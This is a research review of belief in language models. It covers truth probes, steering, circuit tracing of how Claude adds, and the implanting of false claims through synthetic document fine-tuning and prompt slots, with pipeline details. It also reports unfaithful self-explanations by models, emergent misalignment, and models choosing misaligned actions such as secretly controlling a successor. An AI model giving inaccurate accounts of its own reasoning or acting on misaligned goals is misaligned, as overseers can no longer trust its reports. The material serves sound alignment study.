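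In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested a range of models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements. They trained probes on the main stream of activations running through the layers and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and training on varied data produced a direction that worked across subjects. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from narrow training data. However, the probes' outputs for logically related statements were only moderately coherent, so varied training data doesn't fully solve the problem seen with negated statements.

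### Steering as a test of use

Even a probe that is accurate on every subject could be reading information the model doesn't use. The temperature of a car's bonnet shows whether the engine has been running, but cooling the bonnet won't stop the car. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that activations can contain such unused information, and that reading a variable and then changing it is a stronger test than doing either alone.

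Changing it is called steering. Researchers average the activations for true statements, subtract the average for false ones and call the result v. They then replace a statement's activations h with

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength of the change. In the example with two activations, suppose the averages are (1.4, 0.4) for true statements and (0.4, 1.0) for false ones, so v is (1, −0.6). Subtracting v once from the activations for "Paris is in France" leaves (0.5, 1.1), and the probe's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.35. This drop follows from the arithmetic and proves nothing about the model. The test is whether the model then writes something different.

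Yang and Jia steered their models only at the last token of the answer. Steering the activations towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all answers, including correct ones. When steered towards "right", they retracted almost none. The steering direction came from separate trivia and science questions that involved no retractions, so it was unlikely to represent just a tendency to retract. On a set of arithmetic problems, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "wrong" at the point where it had made a mistake led it to the correct final answer in 20 per cent of cases.

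Steering also affected what the models wrote before any retraction. Steering towards "right" made them more likely to stop straight after the answer, while steering towards "wrong" made them more likely to add details, such as the person's birthplace, that could expose an error. People who doubt an answer often check it in the same way. This effect is better evidence that the models use the representation than a change in a true-or-false verdict would be. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a narrower test, in which Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations while it judged whether "Paris is in France" was true. Mendozza and Søgaard also report that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour.

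A sceptic can still doubt what the direction represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) connects a probe's scores with representations that depend on the answer, and denies that probes and steering act on concepts. If that is right, steering might push a model towards a certain kind of reply without changing what it treats as true. One test would be to steer a belief that the reply never mentions, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's example of the umbrella and the newspaper.

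### How a model adds 36 and 59

Probes test for one property at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace whole computations from question to answer in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of simpler units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. In one case, they also compared the computation with the model's own explanation.

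When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path found only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, as if looking up the entry in a memorised table.

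Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. This method works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The method taught at school gets 95 rather than 85 by carrying the 1, but here the rough estimate rules out 85, so no step has to carry anything.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But they found no step that matches the carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

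Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happened because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. Nobody writes down how to add inside a language model, so it had to develop its own method during training. When asked how it had worked, the model endorsed the theory of addition found in arithmetic books.

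The model used this method well beyond exam questions. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if it relied on the feature, since 9 and 9 make 18. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. On a dispositional account, such a wide pattern of reliance is evidence of belief, yet nothing in the model's explanation suggested it.

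### How far the addition case generalises

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical. The examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which their method gave satisfying results, and even there the tracing captures only a small part of what the model does. It might have missed a carrying step, though swapping features showed that the last-digit path was real.

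Claude's explanations of how it reached an answer are sometimes accurate. When Anthropic asked it for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and the researchers found a feature for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of.

Other models may add in a similar way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies suggesting that language models combine the results of operations that each track a sum's remainder after division by some number. The remainder after division by 10, for instance, is the last digit. These studies support Anthropic's account of the mechanism. To find out whether the mismatch is also common, researchers would have to ask each model how it had added.

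Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, considers the evidence from Claude suggestive but not definitive. He looked for carrying in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of its training. Probes could detect from the activations whether a column received a carried 1, about equally well in an early version and the final one. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the model carries digits much as it would claim to.

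Dalton then tried to change the carry by swapping part of the activations between paired sums that were matched except for the carry into one column. If the model relied on the carry, one digit of its answer should have changed and the rest should have stayed the same. For example, 36 + 59 would have come out as 85. A method that learned which part to swap produced the expected answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 pairs for the early version, and in 12.5 per cent for the final one. Replacing the activations outright at selected points never produced it, and steering along the probes' directions also failed. Dalton's results don't settle whether the model holds the carry without using it or stores it in a form or place that these methods missed.

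Carrying did seem to matter when the model wrote out its working. On problems that the final version completed both with and without written working, it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with it. Dalton also blocked the model from using particular statements in its working. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed what the model predicted next more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. Claude had explained its one-word answer after giving it, but the same explanation might have been accurate if Claude had written out the sum first.

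### What internal evidence can decide

A model's internal states can help show whether a false answer is insincere. Yang and Jia's models would have given the same wrong answers whether they treated those answers as true or were concealing what they knew, but the probe's readings would have differed. A tester using only behaviour would have to vary the audience and the incentives, and hope that a model concealing what it knew would then reveal it.

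Researchers could also use internal evidence to test whether a single stored item produces many reactions. Experiments have not settled this question for people like Juliet. In a model, researchers could look for a representation of the claim that a truck and a car push on each other equally, and steer it towards "false". They would then ask the model to state Newton's third law, choose force sensors for the two bumpers and continue a story about a crash. If all three responses changed, they would probably depend on one representation. If only the statement of the law changed, the model would be storing the law it endorses separately from whatever it uses to choose sensors, much as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory of fragments would predict.

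The difference between how a model adds in its activations and how it adds in writing resembles Frankish's distinction between automatic reactions and deliberate reasoning. A model that estimated sums in its activations and carried digits when it wrote out its work would fit his two levels. So far, though, the evidence for estimating comes from one model and the evidence for carrying comes from another.

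Evidence from a model's internal states would not show whether a belief is the stored item or the pattern it produces. Finding a representation would not refute Schwitzgebel's account, and neither would failing to find one. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions from a single number without locating that number in the activations, and it may not be stored in any single place.

Researchers also need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a model. If Yang and Jia had only compared their probe's scores with the facts, the probe would have looked like a bad detector of truth. They could call what it measured a belief because it predicted what the models did next, and steering it controlled that behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile to give researchers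 the results they need. Steering answers part of this criticism because its results are changes in behaviour. But if a probe classified Newton's third law as true while the model kept choosing the larger sensor for the truck, Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use would count against calling the probe's reading a belief.

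## Training on documents that assert claims about the world

When a model relies on Newton's third law, nobody can say which passages in its training data caused this. Researchers can avoid this problem by producing text that asserts a false claim and training a model on it. If the model then acts as though the claim were true, and a copy without this extra training doesn't, the new text caused the difference. The researchers can then check whether the model relies on the claim or only repeats it.

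*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge gained in pretraining. A claim is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, stands by it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents things it knows. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements partly inspired these criteria, but Slocum and colleagues had far more behaviour to study.

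### How to implant a claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Rowan Wang and colleagues described the method in April 2025 on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and Slocum and colleagues built on it. One false claim they used is that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (232°C), when it is about 350°F (177°C).

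The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, which helps keep the documents consistent with each other. For example, if gravity weakened with distance faster than Newton said, the documents would have to agree on whether a year still lasted 365 days.

Another language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises its drafts. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all, and costs roughly $80 per claim.

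A model trained only on these documents tends to mention the claim where it isn't relevant. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, a model might mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also start each synthetic document with a marker, which they exclude from the training loss. The model can then learn that text after the marker is about the claim's topic, without learning to bring up that topic everywhere.

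Finally, they fine-tune the model to predict each next token in this mixture, as in pretraining. In most experiments the model was Llama 3.3 70B, which its developers had already trained as an assistant. The new documents aren't conversations, so if the assistant later recommends 450°F to a user, it is applying a claim it learned from a different kind of text.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts meant to convince the model of the claim, and used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes an association stored in the weights, such as the one between cakes and 350°F.

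They tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model trained on |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of that event |
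| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

Claims about the most recent events are a poor test of the method. The researchers picked surprising real events, and the false claims often said that these events hadn't happened. The false claims were therefore more plausible than the truth, and the model tended to agree with them even before it was trained on the documents.

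### Use in code and estimates

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used a claim by giving them three kinds of task. The first was a practical job, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second was a question about a consequence of the claim that didn't mention the claim itself, such as what temperature safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third was a rough calculation, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded unclear responses.

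The fine-tuned and prompted models mostly responded as if the claims were true, though less often for blatant falsehoods in the practical tasks. Direct editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. The fine-tuned models had trained only on English documents about the claims, but they agreed with the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

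In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. When asked directly, models trained on these paraphrases agreed with the claim about as often as models trained on more varied documents, but they used it much less in related tasks. Similarly, students in Hestenes's physics classes could state Newton's third law before they could use it.

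Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. The varied documents may also have covered more of the test questions. Among 40,000 documents about hot ovens, some probably discuss safety in bakeries, and a model trained on those could recall what the claim implies for safety without working it out. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove every document about one consequence, such as how quickly ovens wear out, before training the model, then test it on that consequence.

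A model can also mention a claim without relying on it. One of the false claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. It listed the invented research among the reasons for the programmes' growth, but calculated the revenue by multiplying 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350 each, and none of these numbers depends on the claim. The oven code is a better test, because a program that heats the oven to 450°F has to use the claim being tested.

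### Resistance to challenge

Slocum and colleagues also tried to persuade the models that the claims were false. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The false claim was that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. When the researchers warned the models about false training, the fine-tuned model still said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. In the debate, the fine-tuned model answered each objection with invented details, such as high turnout in rural counties. Fine-tuned models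 also usually maintained the other false claims, while prompted models often abandoned them, but the fine-tuned models maintained blatantly false claims less reliably.

To check whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. When asked directly, it agreed with the claim about as often as a fine-tuned model did, but it agreed far less often when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also agreed less when a false answer would have caused real harm. In that situation, the fine-tuned models kept agreeing with subtle falsehoods and false accounts of earlier events much more often, so pretending is a poor explanation of their behaviour.

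Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning. The extra reasoning barely changed how often the model agreed with the claims, and the model rarely changed sides partway through. In one response, it noted that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on 450°F. They suspect that its training never rewarded it for questioning what it already took to be true. If so, its persistence is as much evidence about how models reason as about how firmly it held the claims.

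When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, fine-tuned models agreed with the false claim much less often. This doesn't show that they never believed it, since people should also change their minds when they find good evidence. A model without this fine-tuning was swayed about as much by a search result that supported the falsehood, so both shifts may come from a general tendency to trust search results.

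### Internal representation

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to statements about the implanted claims. They counted fine-tuning as successful when the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. It succeeded with most claims, but not with the most blatantly false ones.

Prompting also passed this test, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claims under pressure. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. With the system prompt in place, a model may represent a claim as true and still abandon it a few turns later.

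The researchers then looked for any direction in the activations that would expose the false claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. Since the probe also had to classify the implanted true claims as true, it couldn't succeed just by detecting claims from synthetic documents. It still identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

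A model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can pick out. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, perhaps because their writer kept presenting the claim as unexpected. The probe's direction partly matched features that respond to what is normal or conventional, so it may have picked out claims that the documents presented as surprising. It also partly matched a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which would be consistent with the model storing some claims as suppositions.

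### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

According to Newton, the gravitational force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The implanted law replaces r² with r³. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter of its former strength by Newton's law and to an eighth by the implanted one.

Slocum and colleagues found that the model trained on this claim used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The claim even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked to criticise a text that asserted the law, the model could identify the law as false.

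A model can infer from the request that the text contains a mistake, so any model might object to something. But models trained on more plausible claims usually failed to find the implanted falsehood when given the same kind of request. The hint can help only if the model has retained enough of its earlier knowledge to find the error.

The gravity model both states the false law and uses it, unlike the physics student who recites Newton's first law but draws a curved path. A tester who compared the model's answers to physics questions with its estimates would find that they agreed, and would discover the conflict only if she asked the model to look for mistakes.

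On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is in between believing the inverse-cube law and not believing it. A model that believes* a claim rarely denies it, but this one does so when we would expect a believer to defend it. Such lapses also occur when models aren't asked to criticize a claim. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real, those trained on blatant falsehoods often chose the true one. Schwitzgebel could simply say that the model calculates with the inverse-cube law but doesn't endorse it when assessing it.

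An interpretationist would look for the beliefs and desires that best predict all of this. Perhaps the model believes Newton's law and wants to go along with the documents it trained on. If so, it should return to Newton's law whenever someone asks for its real opinion, as in the warning about false training. That warning only slightly reduced agreement with most claims, but agreement with blatant falsehoods held up less well, so this explanation is more plausible for gravity than for the Kansas vote.

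A simple explanation, from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory of fragments, is that pretraining left the model with Newton's law, fine-tuning added the other law without erasing Newton's, and the prompt determines which one the model retrieves. If so, steering should be able to weaken the law the model uses in calculations without changing the model's criticism.

Frankish's two levels fit less well. If the inverse-cube law belonged to automatic reactions and Newton's law to deliberate reasoning, more reasoning should restore Newton's law. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't reliably weaken even the blatant falsehoods. Qwen3-32B is a different model, but it would be odd if deliberation restored the truth in one model and not the other.

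An engineer accepts Newtonian mechanics as a premise because it is simpler and gives nearly the right answer. Cohen might say that the model likewise only accepts the inverse-cube law as a premise, but that law is no simpler and gives the wrong answers, and nothing suggests that the model chose it for a purpose.

Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion is hard to apply here because the model endorses different sentences on different occasions. Argyris and Schön would call the inverse-cube law the model's theory-in-use for physics problems, but its espoused theory would depend on how the interviewer asked. Attributing the criticism to another persona wouldn't help much either, since the model writes both the calculation and the criticism as the assistant.

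The theory of fragments best explains why both laws are available to the model, though the evidence for it so far is behavioural. To predict what the model will do next, an observer needs Schwitzgebel's kind of description, which specifies the situations in which the model follows each law.

### Documents with a warning label

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began each document with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also specified which statements were false. The warnings weakened belief in blatant falsehoods but made little or no difference to belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false.

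A model can evidently learn from a document even when it can tell that the document is false. Absorbing the claim helps the model predict the document's words, whether or not a warning comes first. Models also believed the claims to about the same degree whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

Texts that debunk a claim won't necessarily spread it. These documents supported the claim for hundreds of words after the warning, whereas a debunking article usually keeps denying it. The closest naturally occurring text might be a novel with a disclaimer on its first page.

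The method failed completely only when the researchers trained the model to pretend. They wrote conversations in which a system prompt stated that the claims were false and told the assistant to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not what it normally treats as true. The model may also have learned a narrower rule, to assert these claims only after an instruction to pretend. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

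### Claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever claim they put in a marked slot in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the slot, and then tested it with claims that were not in the training data.

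They wanted the model to treat the claim as something it already knew, so their measure, the belief rate, counts a response only if the model acts on the claim and never refers to the slot as its source, even in its reasoning. For example, a response that begins "the provided facts state" doesn't count. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate was 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in claims.

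The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000. The method also worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. That model acted on about 90 per cent of the claims, but it did so at most 20 per cent of the time without referring to the slot, so it was mostly following the prompt.

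Beliefs from the slot were also easier to dislodge than those from training on a single claim. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the false claim. The original Qwen3-8B still held the claim at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations, the trained version in 47 per cent, and models trained on a single claim more often than that.

A model trained this way may have learned to rely in general on whatever the slot in the prompt contains. If the claim is removed from the prompt, the model may have no other basis for believing it. Any belief would then belong to the instance given that prompt, much as Gu's smokers believed something about one particular cigarette because the experimenter had told them so.

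### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the slot. The model received a reward of 1 when it acted on the claim without naming its source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose and matched that of single-claim training on some tests, but the increase is hard to interpret because the reward criterion was nearly the same as the one used to measure the belief rate.

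Silence about the source was useful evidence of belief because a model that was merely complying would often mention the source. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that believes a claim is silent 90 per cent of the time, while one that only complies is silent 20 per cent of the time. A silent response then multiplies the odds of belief by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If reinforcement learning teaches the complying model to be silent 85 per cent of the time, the same response multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. The training therefore improves the model's score but makes the score almost useless as evidence of belief.

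One failed run was an extreme case of this. The learning rate was too high, and the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. Its belief rate was a perfect 1.0 because it wrote too little reasoning to mention the slot.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore needed a measure they hadn't trained against. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into the words associated with them. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. At the end of the slot, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained on documents averaged about 0.01 for both.

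This suggests that the trained model no longer flagged the claims as false, but the training may also have made it less likely to flag falsehoods in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put other false statements in the system prompt outside the slot, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The lens predicted resistance to challenge only in the version of the model after reinforcement learning, where claims with a higher count were harder to maintain under pressure. In the version before reinforcement learning, there was no clear relation.

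### Effects on other knowledge

Implanting a claim in a model can also change how it processes unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues compared a model's activations on ordinary web pages before and after fine-tuning. Without the precautions against unwanted mentions, the difference pointed towards the implanted subject even on pages that had nothing to do with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the same kind of training on five false claims, reports that measures to reduce such traces also affected how strongly the model believed the claim. A person who learns how hot an oven should be doesn't usually think about ovens while reading about elections, so the implanted claims differ from ordinary knowledge in this respect.

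Training a model on confident descriptions of things that don't exist may also weaken its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger checked their models for this with a test that Peter Nutter and colleagues devised in 2026. They asked each model whether something was real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to each word. The score is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

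For invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, the original model scored 0.94, the model trained to accept claims from the slot scored 0.84, and models trained on a single false claim averaged 0.62. The single-claim models gave these invented things a 34 per cent chance of being real on average, compared with 1 per cent for the original model. None of the trained models became less likely to accept real things. For famous fictions such as Hogwarts, the single-claim models still scored 0.93.

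Fine-tuning a model on a false claim may change more than its belief about that claim. A model that accepts a false claim about concrete may have learned something about concrete, but it may also have become more credulous about unfamiliar names. Researchers can check for this by asking about invented things unrelated to the claim, as Sutradhar and Roger did.

### From single facts to theories

Most of these experiments implanted isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test large, connected systems of belief, or beliefs about how one should act. A model can change its belief about the temperature in a recipe and keep nearly everything else it knows about baking, but a belief about a law of nature is harder to change without changing others.

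Under the inverse-cube law, the period of a circular orbit of radius r around the sun would be proportional to r², instead of r^1.5 as under Newton's law. A planet four times as far from the sun as the earth would take 16 years to complete an orbit instead of 8. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight push could send the earth spiralling into the sun or away from it. Anyone who accepted the law and thought it through would have to explain why the earth has stayed in orbit. The invented documents can explain some of these conflicts, but the model has trained on a great deal of astronomy that fits only Newton's law.

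Plausibility and connectedness are hard to separate in these results. The gravity claim may be brittle because the model has seen Newton's formula so often, or because much of what it knows depends on the formula. The probability that a model gave to the false answers before the training explained around 60 per cent of the variation in how well a claim took hold, on most measures. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing claims that start out equally improbable but have different numbers of consequences.

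Belief in a norm is also hard to infer from behavior. A judge can check whether a recipe gives 350°F or 450°F, but a model that says promises matter may break one because it cares more about something else. It is similarly hard to tell whether a model believes claims about its own situation. Sutradhar and Roger don't say that their models believed such claims, because a model might act on them only to comply with what it was told.

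## Training on characters and on accounts of AI

Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs one at a time, so a model could learn that cakes bake at 450°F without changing much otherwise. A person from another century would disagree with us about thousands of things at once. Charles Darwin, in 1882, would have said that a substance called the luminiferous ether carries light through space, and he would have known nothing about DNA. A model trained on answers in Darwin's voice may come to treat the ether as real, or it may only say it exists when speaking as Darwin.

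The same doubt arises when the character is an AI assistant. Developers train language models on research papers, news stories and science fiction about how AI systems behave, and then train them to act as AI assistants.

### Speaking as Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon and two colleagues, studied 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as the one about the ether, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

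The experiments used several methods to make Llama 3.3 70B take on each character. The simplest was a system prompt. Another was fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. For example, when asked about a smell that takes him back, Darwin recalls the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forests. A more thorough method, Open Character Training (Maiya et al., 2025), starts with a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that follow it. Llama is trained to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, and then trained on reflective self-descriptions in the character's voice.

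For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, 6 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on each fine-tuned model and scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. A shift of 0.05 means a claim moved a twentieth of the way from false to true. They also adapted two tests of belief depth. In one, they wrote a claim into the model's side of a conversation, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model defended it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

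| What Llama 3.3 70B trained on | Shift in the truth probe | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a constitution | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on answers in a character's voice claimed the right identity 98 per cent of the time, and a judge model gave their views an average score of 87 out of 100 for being in character. Yet they usually gave up the character's false beliefs after one mild objection, often without dropping the character.

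The models defended claims that were true and accepted in the character's era 65 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for false claims accepted in that era. Darwin couldn't have known which of his beliefs later scientists would reject, so a model that defends his true beliefs much more often than his false ones is probably using modern knowledge that he lacked. His system prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a model imitating his manners might well back down, but that probably doesn't explain why it would do so more often on false claims.

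The probe's readings support this explanation. Before training on in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs averaged about 0.38 on the scale, perhaps because claims that educated people once accepted sound plausible. After training, their average was 0.43. Claims that were true and accepted at the time averaged 0.86.

Character training from a constitution had a stronger effect. Models trained this way defended 62 per cent of the character's false beliefs but only 13.5 per cent of similar claims that the character would have rejected, so the training hadn't simply made them stubborn. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

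Both kinds of character model still had the character's system prompt when they were tested on what they would defend, so these beliefs, if the models hold them at all, may belong to the persona. The same model might immediately give up its belief in the ether when acting as the ordinary assistant. Repeating the tests without the system prompt would help show whether character training had changed anything outside the role.

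### Whether emergent misalignment changes beliefs

In the table's row for bad medical advice, the shift of 0.28 is an average for only the two of 13 categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The other two figures in the row cover all 13 categories, including ordinary facts such as which country Paris is the capital of. The average shift over all 13 is about 0.11, so the 0.28 doesn't show that bad medical advice changed beliefs more than the other training in the table.

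That is close to the 0.12 for character training, but the 0.12 is hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it once as the shift in the characters' false beliefs, and elsewhere as the gap between those beliefs and the claims the characters would have rejected. The probe for that gap also read an earlier layer than the probe for the medical model.

Even so, training on medical advice moved false statements denying atrocities such as the Holocaust by 0.29, more than a quarter of the way towards true. In a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, training on insecure code moved the same category by 0.23. Only 1.3 per cent of that model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, so an observer relying on those answers could easily have missed the change.

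For ordinary facts, the probe's reading of false statements moved by only 0.01, but the model still defended such statements at high rates once the researchers had written them into its side of the conversation. Its behaviour changed without a matching change in what it seemed to treat as true, so its defence of a false capital city is weak evidence that it believed the falsehood.

The model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and true ones only 35 per cent, so it wasn't simply refusing to back down. It may have learned to give bad answers. Such a model would tend both to abandon truths and to insist on falsehoods, because both mislead the user.

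Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its worldview. To check whether the amount of training could explain the difference, they trained Llama with the same settings on an equal number of answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. This model defended 3 per cent of the claims in the test, compared with 46 per cent for the model trained on medical advice.

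Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the directions of the truth probes before and after training, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At the same layer, the cosine was 0.82 after training on in-character answers and 0.58 after training on bad medical advice. After character training it was 0.40. They take a larger change in direction as a sign that the model's worldview has changed. If they are right, character training changed it more than bad medical advice did.

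A turn could also mean that the new probe detects something other than truth. When the researchers used the original model's probe on the medical model, the shift in statements about atrocities grew. For character training, using the original probe shrank the gap between the two kinds of false claim from 0.20 to 0.04, though the gap reappeared when they reset the probe's scale. The evidence that training changed what the model treats as true is therefore stronger for atrocities than for the ether.

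### Documents about how AI systems behave

Nearly all developers train their models to act as AI assistants. A model that has learned from fiction and research papers that AI systems deceive people might therefore deceive people when it acts as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They tested it by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed only in its text about AI.

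The researchers trained one model on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, which they left unchanged. For a second model, they removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9 per cent of the text, and replaced them with other web pages. For two more models, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The AI acts well in one set, often after considering acting badly, and acts badly in the other.

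The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developer's goals or secretly follow the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

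| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

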